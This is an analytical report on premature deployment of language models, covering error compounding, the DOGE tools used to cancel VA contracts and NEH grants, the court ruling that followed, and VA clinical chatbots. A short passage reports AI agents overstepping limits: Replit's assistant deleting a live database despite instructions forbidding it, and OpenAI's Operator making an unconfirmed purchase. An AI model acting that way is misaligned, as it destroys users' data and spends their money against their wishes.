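# Premature Deployment of Language Models in Government and Industry, and the Failures That Follow

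## What premature deployment and brittleness mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments and companies have put LLMs to work in hospitals, grant reviews, call centres, software operations and military systems. Many of these systems do useful work, but some were deployed prematurely, meaning that the model went into service before anyone had measured how often it got the job wrong, or after the organisation had let go the people who would have noticed. How badly a premature deployment turns out depends on the organisation as well as the model.

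### Models, hallucinations and agents

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model predicts the next fragment of a text well. Further training makes it follow instructions. A tenant can paste in a lease, ask for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler and have a usable draft in seconds. The model builds the draft fragment by fragment from patterns in its training text, not from a rule written for boiler letters, so it can handle requests that nobody foresaw. The same request can also produce a different letter the second time.

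A hallucination is output that a model states as fact although its source material or the world does not support it. Suppose the tenant also asks which section of the housing code sets the deadline for repairs, and the answer cites a section that does not exist, in the same confident tone as the rest. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) attributes hallucinations to models favouring likely wording over truth. A careful tenant would look the section up, but Vinay worries more about hallucinations inside automated systems, where one program passes the invented fact to the next and no error message appears.

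An agent is a language model connected to tools so it can take actions such as changing files or servers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a flight by searching, checking times, baggage allowances and airline reviews, applying any discounts and making the booking. A bad booking is worse than a badly written paragraph because the money has already been spent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two harmful actions by agents in 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase that the user had not confirmed.

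### Two tests for premature deployment

A deployment is premature when an organisation starts using a system for a real task before it knows how often the system makes mistakes on that task, or before it has the people and procedures to catch and undo them.

The error rate has to be measured on the task the model will actually do. Neither a high score on a law exam nor a vendor's demonstration shows how often a model misreads a benefits claim. The organisation has to run the system repeatedly on its own records and compare the results with answers it trusts. A trial in which staff do the work as before and discard the model's version is a way to measure the error rate, and is not yet a deployment in this sense. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent should meet minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before it moves from a pilot into production, much as an aircraft system needs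 certification before it flies. The error rate need not be tiny. An office that knows one summary in twenty is wrong can assign enough staff to handle the errors, or decide that the tool is not worth using.

Catching an error takes a person or a program with the time, knowledge and authority to reject the output. Whether anyone can undo the error depends on the action. A clerk can correct a draft letter, and an airline may refund a ticket. A deleted database can be restored only if someone kept a copy. Nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building, so the check has to come before any action of that kind. An escaped error is a model's error that passes human review and takes effect. Such errors get through partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so an organisation does not pass the second test merely by naming a reviewer.

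Misuse, unlike premature deployment, requires ill will. A fraudster who has a model write convincing phishing emails is misusing a tool that works, and the harm has little to do with the model's error rate. Prompt injection can involve both problems. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. The attack is misuse, but if the operator gave an agent access to confidential files and untrusted web pages without testing for such attacks, the operator also deployed too early.

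Language model failures also differ from ordinary software bugs. A payroll program that miscalculates overtime usually does so every time, and a programmer can find the faulty line and repair it. In public administration, staff can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, but the reasons behind a model's suggestion to deny someone a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings. Vinay lists fifteen ways in which deployed systems go wrong, and several have no close parallel in older software. A long conversation can push early instructions out of the model's working text, so that the system no longer follows them. A supplier's update to the model can disrupt behaviour that had been stable for months. An operator who switches to a cheaper model may lose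 accuracy without triggering any alert. Vinay classes these as failures of the whole system, and most organisations have to fix them at that level because they cannot retrain the model.

### Brittleness in the model and in the organisation

Brittleness is the tendency of a system, including the organisation around it, to work in ordinary conditions and fail sharply when conditions change.

A language model's brittleness comes from uneven skill. People who can do a hard task can usually do the easy version too, and managers rely on this when they judge a new employee from a few samples of work. That inference is unsafe for language models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs only looking up and adding, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate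 on the first turn. Yet the best performer in that experiment, the open model Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate reasoning. When such reasoning was allowed, the same researchers found that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of the time, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. The 15-turn figure is therefore specific to the models and set-up tested in 2025, and a different set-up can greatly change the point at which a model fails.

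Agents can also fail when a request is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", or one that has trouble when a database returns its columns in a different order. In their tests, which covered models up to mid-2026, agents mostly coped well with broken tools and rearranged data, but many had more difficulty with rephrased instructions. This is a problem for anyone who serves the public, because people phrase requests in ways the tests did not cover.

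An organisation becomes brittle when it loses the staff, records and procedures that would let it carry on if the model failed or was withdrawn. The loss does not show while the model works, because costs fall and cases are still processed. If the supplier then withdraws the model, or a type of case arises that it handles badly, the organisation finds that none of its remaining staff remember how to do the work by hand.

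*Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that his agency could no longer keep a person in the loop for AI tasks because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted agents to hold minimal privileges, and would run them without a person only on well-analysed networks with continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's remark is not a policy, and he described no failure. But while technical limits on an agent's access contain the damage from a wrong action, they do not help much with a wrong answer that the agent was permitted to give, which a human reviewer might catch.

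### Why high skill is not reliability

A model may have the skill to do a task, but it is reliable only if it does the task every time. Rabanser and colleagues borrow their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They ask whether a system gives the same result on repeated runs (consistency), whether it holds up when conditions change (robustness), whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and how much damage its failures cause (safety). A model can become more accurate on average while barely improving on some of these measures.

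Long tasks widen the gap because each added step is another chance to fail. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps in a row with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | under 1% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

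An office that handles a thousand such 20-step cases a day at 99% accuracy per step gets about 180 of them wrong. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to estimate the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen success rate *s*, which is roughly ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, the limit is about 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A short test would barely show that improvement, yet it makes the feasible task ten times as long. If a deployer wants 95% success, the limits are about 5 and 51 steps.

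The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, and that no mistake gets repaired. Neither assumption holds well in practice. The more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in a model's record of its earlier turns, the less accurate the model was on later turns. Larger models showed the effect too, while models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. It finds that failures cluster, so that a run tends either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. An organisation that samples a handful of good runs before launch may therefore learn very little about the bad ones.

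Repairing errors along the way makes long tasks more reliable. Suppose a check after every step catches nine errors in ten and the agent then redoes the step. The failure rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.1%, and the 20-step task succeeds about 98% of the time, the same as for an unchecked model that is ten times more accurate. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through a 196-step record of tool calls that depended on one another. A single wrong digit ruins such a calculation. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by having the model repeat each small operation and comparing the answers.

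Office work can seldom be checked this cleanly. A fingerprint is either right or wrong, but there is no correct answer against which to check a judgment of a grant application's merit. Repeating a task also helps only if the attempts fail in different ways. If the agency's own manual is out of date, five runs will all apply the same wrong rule. A person who reads only the finished product checks once, after twenty chances for error. For Rabanser and colleagues, whether an agent is reliable enough depends on its autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be acceptable when someone reviews its work, but unacceptable when its output is the final action.

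### Adoption and the intermediate term

Organisations are adopting AI before these questions are settled. According to the latest round of the Census Bureau's regular business survey, which Goldman Sachs reported in December 2026, 25.0% of US business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI exceeds 60%. The national figure was between 17% and 20% in the spring, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Counting firms understates how many workers are affected because large employers are more likely to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment.

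Older figures are not comparable with these. Until November 2025 the survey question covered AI use in "producing goods or services", and since then it has covered use in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts both versions for firms with 250 or more employees. The share using AI was about 12% in September 2025 under the old question, about 30% by February 2026 under the new one, and 40.7% in October. The change in wording may account for most of the first jump. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, to comply with an executive order that renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence".

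Other measures are much higher. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses in the company Ramp's index of corporate spending paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index covers only Ramp's customers and leaves out free tools. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while about nine in ten reported no effect so far on employment or productivity. These measures show how widely AI has spread but very little about how much depends on it, because they count a firm where one clerk drafts emails with AI the same as a firm that has handed its complaints desk to an agent.

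The main source on the US government's use of AI is an official inventory. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that it listed 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier. Brookings puts the rise at 69% because it uses a higher count for 2024. It also finds that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet started, so the total overstates what agencies run. Many of the entries are not language models. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from the government's audit office (GAO), found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, out of 1,110 AI uses that year. The inventory also has large gaps, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Brookings notes that the figures also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government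 Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit launched in 2025. Gallup found that similar shares of public-sector and private-sector employees used AI at work in the last quarter of 2025, at 43% and 41%.

Language models have improved very fast, and organisations understandably want them. As of late 2026, the strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and work for long stretches as agents. They have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

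This combination defines the intermediate term, the period in which models are good enough for wide adoption but not reliable enough to run unchecked on the task in question. During this period, a model is right so often that paying someone to review its output seems wasteful, but wrong often enough that the review is still necessary. An organisation under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut the reviewer's job.

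The period ends at different times for different tasks. It may already have ended for drafting a letter that the sender will read, but may not have for deciding a benefits claim without review. It also depends on the model. A failure in early 2025 is evidence about the model and set-up used then, and a newer model might not repeat it. Organisations improve more slowly, because an agency can switch to a better model in an afternoon but needs months to hire and train the people who check it.

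## Language models used to pick government contracts and grants for cancellation

An executive order of 26 February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. In March, DOGE staff used language models to choose spending to cancel at two US agencies. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, an engineer wrote a program that sorted contracts into those to keep and those to drop. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives, a DOGE staff member entered short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT.

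### How the veterans' contract tool worked

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded the online sales company Gumroad, started on 17 March. He had no formal training in AI and no experience of health care or government. By his second day he had written a first version of the tool with help from AI. He then spent a week downloading VA contracts to his laptop and analysing them. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, and published its findings in June 2025. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), the reporters also checked public contracting websites to see which of the contracts the VA had cancelled. The evidence about the tool's design is therefore unusually good, but much less has come out about what the VA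 did with the results.

The program ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice. The first pass extracted basic facts, such as the contract number and total value. The second classified the contract as "munchable" or not, using Lavingia's word for a contract that the VA could cancel. Both passes began with the same general instructions, which included text about cancellation and about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), even though the first pass was only supposed to extract facts. Experts told ProPublica that such irrelevant instructions can confuse a model.

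On both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. The opening pages of a VA contract contain little more than a summary, and the details of the work usually come later. Other OpenAI models accepted inputs more than 50 times as long, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

The first pass got many contract values badly wrong. When the text contained several dollar figures, the model sometimes returned an irrelevant one, and in other cases the program had given it an outdated version of the contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The VA did not need a language model for this step, because the public database USASpending already holds accurate contract values. The error was also easy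 to spot, since sorting the results by value would have shown the same figure more than a thousand times in a row.

On the second pass, the model had to rate each contract by its distance from patients. According to GIJN, Level 0 was direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, and was safe from cancellation. Level 1 included consultants whose work the VA could not take over itself. The contracts to cut were those several layers removed from veterans' care, along with anything related to DEI.

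Lavingia did not define most of the terms that determined whether the model flagged a contract, including "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" and DEI. He also asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable without telling it what the government normally pays. In practice, the model relied on two tests. Nearly every justification mentioned direct patient care, and about a third of the time the model flagged a contract on the grounds that VA staff could do the work.

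Because of the patient-care test, the model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. Its output described one as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That description is accurate, but a modern hospital cannot run without a network. For one records and billing contract, the output described the services as essential to accuracy but still classed them as administrative support that the VA could drop. The model also flagged a core piece of the VA's procurement system.

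The in-house test required knowledge that no contract contains. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that judging which jobs the VA could take over requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and available staff. He added that some of the listed services are cheaper to buy from outside, and that doing them internally could take staff away from patients. The VA also had a hiring freeze, as Lavingia acknowledged, and the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 jobs. A more capable model could have read the whole contract, but it still could not have determined from the text who would do the work after a cancellation.

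In one case, missing information counted in favour of cancellation. The model marked every field for a contract "not found" but still flagged it, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, the hoists that staff use to move patients, and described them as critical safety devices. A line or two of code that sent any contract with blank fields to a person for review would have avoided the mistake.

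The revisions also favored flagging more contracts. Lavingia thought one block of instructions probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. If a developer corrects only those errors, the tool will flag more and more contracts that the agency needs.

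### From the flagged list to actual cancellations

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia accepted that it made mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He put the number of VA contracts at 90,000 (the department says 76,000) and said nobody could review them all by hand in 30 days. The deadline was short, but the government had set it. At 20 minutes a contract, a first reading of all 76,000 would have taken about 150 people working full time for the month. Finding that many people at short notice would have been hard, but the VA employs nearly half a million.

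He defended the list mainly by saying it was only a starting point. He gave it to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top. He said that no contract ended "without human review" and that staff had corrected the wrong dollar values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, said that agency contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He added that if work provided services to veterans, or if the VA could not do it itself, the VA would not cancel it without a contingency plan. He called the review a "commonsense precedent".

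If that account is right, the VA met part of the second test for a safe deployment, because people reviewed the model's output before the VA acted on it. It is less clear how well they could check it. Employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. Those episodes suggest that reviewers could expect little time, though they do not show how the VA reviewed his list.

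By June 2025 the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the tool's list, including maintenance of a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, blood sample analysis for a VA research project, and tools for measuring and improving nursing care. The count could be higher, because Democrats in Congress had asked for details of the cancellations and not received them. The overlap does not prove that the tool caused any particular cancellation, because DOGE was picking out contracts before the tool existed and officials had their own reasons for cutting. ProPublica documented lost support for research and nursing, but no patient injury traced to the tool. After the reporting appeared, Senate Democrats called for a federal investigation. The VA declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

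### Why most flags can be wrong even when the tool is usually right

ProPublica's examples show what kinds of mistakes the VA tool made, but not how often it made them. The error rate matters, and the share of contracts an agency can do without matters just as much, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose 500 of an agency's 10,000 contracts are dispensable, and a tool correctly classifies 90% of the dispensable contracts and 90% of the rest. The tool flags 450 of the dispensable contracts, but it also flags 950 of the 9,500 that the agency needs. Of the 1,400 flagged contracts, 68% should not have been flagged. A manager who hears that the tool is 90% accurate might wrongly expect 90% of the flags to be right.

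This happens because needed contracts outnumber dispensable ones 19 to 1. A small error rate on the needed contracts therefore produces more flags than a high success rate on the dispensable ones. If *d* is the share of contracts that are dispensable and *a* is the tool's accuracy on both kinds, the share of flags that are wrong is (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) + *da*]. The table applies this formula to 10,000 contracts.

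| Dispensable contracts | Accuracy | Contracts flagged | Needed contracts among them | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1,080 | 990 | 92% |
| 5% | 90% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 20% | 90% | 2,600 | 800 | 31% |
| 5% | 95% | 950 | 475 | 50% |
| 5% | 99% | 590 | 95 | 16% |

A tool like this can still be useful. It reduces the number of contracts that people have to read closely from 10,000 to 1,400, and it misses only 50 dispensable ones. But this helps only if somebody actually reads the 1,400. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong flags and approve all the right ones, the agency cancels 640 contracts, including 190 that it needs. If they catch 95%, it cancels about 48 that it needs. Reviewers will do worse if they tend to trust the model or see only its one-sentence justification.

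Real errors are also less evenly spread than the hypothetical ones. A tool that fails to link internet service to patient care will tend to flag every internet contract, so the agency may lose most of that service rather than scattered, unrelated contracts. But this clustering makes the errors easier to find, because a reviewer who notices two flagged internet contracts can search for the rest.

### The humanities grants

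At the NEH, DOGE staff cancelled grants over the objections of the official who was supposed to decide. Most of the evidence comes from *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a long ruling by a federal judge in New York that draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which disclosed any use of AI. The details emerged after the judge ordered a proper search and the government produced about 3,700 more.

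An NEH grant normally goes through expert review panels, then agency staff, then a council of private citizens before the chair approves it. Cancellation was very rare. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had spent about two decades at the agency, could recall only a couple of cases, in which the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

Early in 2025, NEH staff rated the grants awarded under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, both in their twenties and with no experience administering grants, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into lists, including one called "Craziest Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for DEI connections in grants that the staff had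 rated not applicable.

Fox asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, then a brief explanation. The prompt then included the short description of the project from the agency's spreadsheet. Fox did not define DEI, and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

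Many of the answers made little sense. ChatGPT linked a project to digitise radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra to DEI because it shared "valuable cultural heritage". It also linked DEI to the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the laws of classical Rome, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. For a whaling museum, the model seems to have based its answer on the word "inclusive" in a sentence about exhibition design.

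McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel and supplied them. That is a reasonable guess, but the wording of the question may explain the answers just as well. Almost any humanities project relates to somebody's culture or history, and the words "at all" meant that even the faintest link could justify a yes. The 120-character limit on answers left no room to say that a link was trivial. At the VA, the model made factual errors when it invented contract values, whereas here it often gave a poor answer to a question that had no clear right one.

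Fox merged the answers with the staff ratings to produce the final lists, which had a column headed "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written the entries. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon found that the documents contradicted him.

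Between 1 and 3 April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon found that DOGE ended 1,057 of them solely because it had classed them as related to DEI. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Several recipients had planned their work around the money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark with a $60,000 fellowship, said she had to take leave from teaching to receive the grant, then lost the rest of it partway through the year.

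A better model would probably have saved few of these projects. Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants on the day they met and noted that the agency could presumably claw back the unspent money. McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate". ChatGPT made it quick to attach a reason to each cancellation. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

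### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the scholarly associations and individual recipients who had sued, and permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. She gave three legal grounds:

- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the agency's chair. No law gave DOGE any power to cancel them, and an executive order cannot create one.
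- **Free speech.** NEH grants pay for the recipients' own expression, not the government's. Cancelling them because they seemed to favour DEI was discrimination against a viewpoint, and cancelling them as "Biden grants" penalised a perceived political association.
- **Equal protection.** DOGE had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick grants, both in Fox's keyword searches and in the ChatGPT explanations that he adopted.

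None of these grounds depends on how accurate ChatGPT was. If Fox had read every application and sorted them by hand, DOGE would still have had no authority, and the free speech problem would have remained. McMahon wrote that what mattered was the deliberate attempt to single out disfavoured ideas, whether or not the classifications were coherent. Some of the most damaging evidence came from answers that Fox thought were right. ChatGPT had linked a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, to DEI because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed in testimony, explaining that the film focused on "a singular race". This evidence helped establish the equal protection violation.

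Separately, McMahon faulted Fox for leaving DEI undefined, relying on cursory descriptions and adopting ChatGPT's answers without any meaningful check. She also rejected a defence that other agencies may try. Government lawyers had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and compared the argument to a lawyer blaming AI for invented case citations. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* suggests that this part of the ruling could set a precedent in other AI cases, although a district court's decision does not bind other judges.

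The ruling does not settle when an agency may use a language model to screen grants. The plaintiffs had also argued that the mass cancellation was arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually, and this claim challenged the method most directly. McMahon did not decide it, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it. The decision leaves open whether an agency with proper authority and a lawful criterion could legally use an equally careless prompt.

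The government argued more broadly that it had lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced discretionary spending, according to *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026). It also argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in a different court. It appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* lists equal protection among the questions before the appeals court. The plaintiffs have an older appeal in the same court over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, not the grants, according to ACLS (2026), one of the associations that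 sued.

McMahon suspended the cancellations in July 2025 and stopped the NEH from giving the money to anyone else, but she did not order it to pay the recipients because she believed such an order had to come from the Court of Federal Claims. The NEH had begun to restore the grants by 30 June 2026, almost 15 months after the cancellation letters went out.

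## General chatbots in veterans' hospitals

In the year that DOGE staff ran the VA's contracts through a language model, clinicians in its hospitals were using two general-purpose chatbots to draft patient notes. The VA built one, VA GPT, and Microsoft supplies the other, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The department had approved both for work with patient health information but had not put them through the safety checks it required of another tool that did much the same job.

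The evidence comes from the VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), a watchdog independent of the department's managers. It opened a national review on 14 October 2025. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 15 January, gave an early warning of a "potential patient safety risk". The full findings followed on 11 June in VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders of the health service and the IT office. They did not test the chatbots or search patient records for mistakes. The review is therefore strong evidence about missing safeguards, but it documented no harm to any patient.

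### What clinicians did with the chatbots

A clinician pastes clinical information, such as the transcript of an appointment, into the chatbot and asks for a visit note. The chatbot returns a draft, which the clinician can copy into the patient's electronic record or use to support a medical decision.

The VA had no way to measure how many clinicians used chatbots on patients' cases. The closest available figures were for two discussion sites about AI, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over the 90 days to 6 January 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that some news coverage reported more than 15,000 staff using the chatbots, apparently by adding the two figures. The sum may count some people twice, and people active on the discussion sites may not have used a chatbot on a patient's case.

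The inspectors learned more from an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and 6 for other purposes. These shared prompts show that clinical writing was an ordinary use of the chatbots, though not how often anyone used each prompt. The VA encouraged this use with presentations, training and tip sheets, although one of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the two chatbots "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". Nobody centrally checked the prompts or the chatbots' output.

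The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They used standardised, peer-reviewed prompts and compared the output with the original material. VA clinicians had no such set of tested prompts.

### The high-impact label

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. OMB's *Memo 25-21*, issued on 3 April 2025, orders agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow down adoption. It also orders them to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights, health or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to diagnose, assess or treat patients is high-impact. An agency that disagrees about a particular use must give its reasons in writing.

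For every high-impact use, OMB requires an agency to:

- test the AI before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, including a review by someone who did not help develop the system and a signature from whoever accepts the risk;
- monitor performance and adverse effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer those affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
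- collect feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to document all this and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical work.

The VA gave the high-impact label to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool then in pilots that listens to an appointment and drafts the note. It did not give the label to VA GPT or Copilot Chat, although most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared did a similar job. The scribe came with testing, monitoring and a feedback loop, but a doctor who pasted a transcript of an appointment into VA GPT had none of these protections.

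The scribe was easier to classify because it has only one purpose. A general chatbot can write both a party invitation and a discharge summary, so it is hard to judge the risk from its description. But OMB's definition depends on what people do with the output, so the VA could have left the chatbots unlabelled for office work and treated clinical notes as a separate, high-impact use.

VA leaders instead compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed the responsibility of the individual user. The comparison is partly reasonable, since doctors look things up online and remain responsible for what they do with the results. But VA OIG called it flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while a chatbot transforms its sources into new text. That makes the output harder to check. A doctor who follows a link can see who published the page and read the original wording. To check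 a drafted note, the doctor has to compare it with everything said in the appointment, and if the chatbot left out an allergy, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. At the time of the review, neither chatbot could search the web, though Copilot Chat has since gained that ability.

After the January warning, a VA official made a better argument for the department, saying that "clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. If so, the chatbot's draft might not be a principal basis for any decision. OMB accepts that AI can contribute to a decision without being high-impact, but says the label can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision. The official's argument would also exempt the scribe. Nothing in the VA's 2025 inventory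 suggests that the department had made this argument formally. The inventory lists 367 AI uses, 215 of them high-impact, and none in the category for uses that were presumed high-impact but then judged not to be.

The push for speed was part of the explanation. One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG agreed that this fitted OMB's order to cut bureaucracy, but found that it overlooked the order to match safeguards to the risk. Emails published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, show that Charles Worthington, then the VA's chief AI officer, knew of both orders. The day after OMB issued the memo, he summarized it to colleagues as "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". Later that month he proposed telling the department's AI leaders to pursue AI aggressively, with "common sense safeguards" in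 sensitive areas such as health care.

### How many errors to expect

The review contains no error rate for the VA's chatbots. To indicate the size of the risk, the inspectors cited *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments, mostly varying the prompt or the sequence of steps, and in each one GPT-4 wrote 25 notes from transcripts of mock primary-care appointments. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

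Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of the hallucinations were major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the doctors found 1,712 (3.45%) that the notes should have covered but left out, and 286 of these omissions were major. About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, in which the note contradicts what was said. The negations worried the researchers most because they tended to appear in the treatment plan, where a later reader cannot tell which version is true.

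VA OIG reported the hallucination rate as 1.5% without saying 1.5% of what. A reader could easily assume that 1.5% of notes contain a hallucination, but the rate is per sentence, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. In 10,000 notes of that length, the expected number of hallucinated sentences is

10,000 × 29 × 191 / 12,999 ≈ 4,300,

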